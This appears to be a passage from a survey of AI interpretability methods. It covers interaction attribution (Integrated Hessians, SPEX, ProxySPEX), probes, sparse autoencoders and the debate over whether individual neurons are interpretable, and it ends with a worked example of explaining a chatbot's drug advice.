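Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

All the entries sum to the change in output, and the entries for one feature sum to its ordinary IG attribution. Janizek and colleagues interpret a feature's entry with itself as the main effect left after subtracting its interactions. This is risky because, in the product, neither input has any effect without the other, yet half the total is in the entries for x₁ with x₁ and x₂ with x₂. The mixed entries are good evidence of an interaction, but a feature's entry with itself does not measure what the feature does alone.

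Interactions can also explain why a feature gets an attribution of zero. Janizek and colleagues trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is back at its baseline level and IG gives both features zero, just as it does when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives each feature an interaction of 5.48 with itself and −5.48 with the other, which shows the two effects that cancel. In a model that judges film reviews, "painfully" had a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny".

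Integrated Hessians uses a baseline, as IG does, and a version called Expected Hessians averages over baselines from the training data. ReLU networks are a problem for the method because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve before computing the explanation, which needs no retraining but explains a slightly different network. Fewer than 300 sample points were usually enough for the entries to add up to the change in output from the baseline, but each point requires second derivatives for every pair of features, and 500 features have about 125,000 pairs.

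In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) extend the idea by applying IG three or more times. They fitted a model to 500 noisy samples from a formula with two three-way products, and the third-order attributions recovered both. The table of attributions grows quickly with the order, reaching a million entries for triples of 100 features. The credit is also spread over more entries. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each of the 27 entries is 1/27, so only 6/27 of the total is in entries that involve all three inputs.

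### Finding interactions among hundreds of features

A prompt of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the fact that few of these groups usually matter. They write the model's output under each pattern of masked words as a sum of plus-or-minus terms, one for each group:

f(m) = Σₖ F(k) · (−1)^(number of words in group k that are present).

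The coefficient F of the pair is ¼ for x₁x₂ and 0 for (x₁ + x₂)/2. SPEX chooses the masks so that each measurement adds many coefficients together. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, planned changes to the masks flip its sign in a pattern that identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts that group's contribution and searches for the next group.

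SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. On long inputs, it predicted language models' outputs for new masks up to 20% better than additive methods did. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people marked as necessary.

ProxySPEX, the later method by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. It relies on a further pattern: a group tends to matter only if its smaller subgroups do. In two tasks, dropping one feature from a leading group left another leading group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits a set of trees to the outputs, and reads the coefficients from the trees. Its predictions were on average 15% to 25% better than the lasso's. With the same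 limited number of runs, SPEX often did no better than the lasso.

The trees can miss an important group if none of its subgroups are important. Keeping only the largest coefficients can also lose information, so *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) computes the interactions directly from the trees.

With extra runs of the model, SPEX can find interactions between words that SHAP's scores for individual words do not show. Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026)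 reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the explanation that the model reacted to the familiar version of the puzzle, although it doesn't prove that all four words were necessary.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on a history exam. In the first three layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions mattered more, mainly among heads in the same layer. On this task, summing the contributions of single heads is therefore more reliable in the first three layers than in later ones.

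These methods still use a baseline. In the experiments above, removing a word means replacing it with a mask token, and removing a head means setting its output to zero. With a different replacement, a different group of words could appear to interact.

### What does a component represent?

An attribution can rank neuron 2,760 first without showing what that neuron does. To find out, researchers need methods that connect activations with meanings.

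A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. Training one requires labelled examples but little compute. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited their probes to k neurons, and with k = 1 they could locate single neurons highly relevant to a property.

Probes can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden layer copies both x₁ and x₂, but the output depends only on the copy of x₁. A probe on that layer can read x₂ perfectly, even though x₂ has zero attribution. A probe's results also depend on which training examples lack the property it is meant to detect, much as attributions depend on the baseline. For example, a probe trained to distinguish French from English might only learn to detect accented letters, and would then mistake Spanish for French.

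Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite activations as sums of learned features, so nobody has to specify in advance which properties to look for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes an SAE that split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of the features were invisible in the activations of single neurons.

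The drawback is that researchers then explain the SAE's inexact copy of the activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

Many papers had reported the error in a way that made it look smaller, as the share of loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, rises to 3.3 with the SAE, and rises to 10 with the activations at zero. The SAE then recovers 96% of the loss. If we instead use average activations as the reference, and they give a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 85%. The commenter leogao, replying to Bushnaq, called the zero reference misleading for this reason.

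*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary language without labelled examples. The descriptions still need to be tested, because a fluent description may leave out information the model used.

### Are the neurons legible after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an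 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In the finished neuron, these jobs might look unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgement, because it changes with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

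*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, has firmer measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many small networks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. A harder test of a "Colorado" neuron would use passages about Utah instead.

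In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

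Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read what a neuron adds. The J-lens averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, and very noisy gradients at some positions can corrupt the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The evidence about what neurons mean therefore depends partly on the same kind of linear approximation as attribution.

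The strongest objection based on measurements concerns the number of neurons rather than their meaning. A person could understand each neuron needed to produce a word and still be unable to follow how they produce it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, the share of neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps rises from about 8% to 18% if we include the shared expert, which is active on every token.

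*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. This result may not apply to current models, since Cammarata argues that newer architectures have made neurons easier to understand.

The argument for using learned features is stronger in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to represent more features than there are dimensions in the stream but not in the MLPs, where interference would cause too much noise. One reason Linsefors gives is that parameter decomposition found fewer MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If this is right, researchers who favor neurons and those who favor learned features are partly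 describing different parts of the model, and neurons could be used for the MLPs and learned features for the stream.

The choice of method also depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Someone with many labelled examples of a known problem should probably train a probe, while an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for could start with the neurons.

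### One answer, five questions

Suppose a chatbot advises a patient not to take ibuprofen. The prompt mentions that the patient takes a diuretic and the blood pressure drug lisinopril. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with both, and a doctor wants to know whether the chatbot gave its advice for that reason.

Since the doctor already suspects two drugs, four runs are enough to test for an interaction. Suppose the output, the logit for "no" minus the logit for "yes", is −2 with neither drug in the prompt, −1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. Of the total change of 5, each drug accounts for 1 by itself, and the remaining 3 appears only when both are present. IG or SHAP could assign 2.5 to each drug, which would hide the interaction.

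| Question | Suitable method | Cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered? | gradient attribution, or LIME or SHAP without access to the weights | a few passes, or hundreds to thousands of runs | replacement words or mask tokens |
| Did the two drugs matter only together? | the four runs above, or ProxySPEX if nobody suspects a particular pair | four runs, or a few thousand | replacement words or mask tokens |
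| Does the model represent the kidney risk? | a probe | labelled prompts and a small classifier | prompts without the risk |
| Which internal components contributed, and what do they represent? | attribution to neurons or SAE features, with descriptions of each | a few passes, plus the descriptions and perhaps a trained SAE | a matched prompt with harmless drugs |
| Does changing those components change the advice? | activation patching | one run per component | the same matched prompt |

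If the probe detects the risk but patching the components that carry it doesn't change the advice, the model probably represented the danger and output "no" for some other reason.
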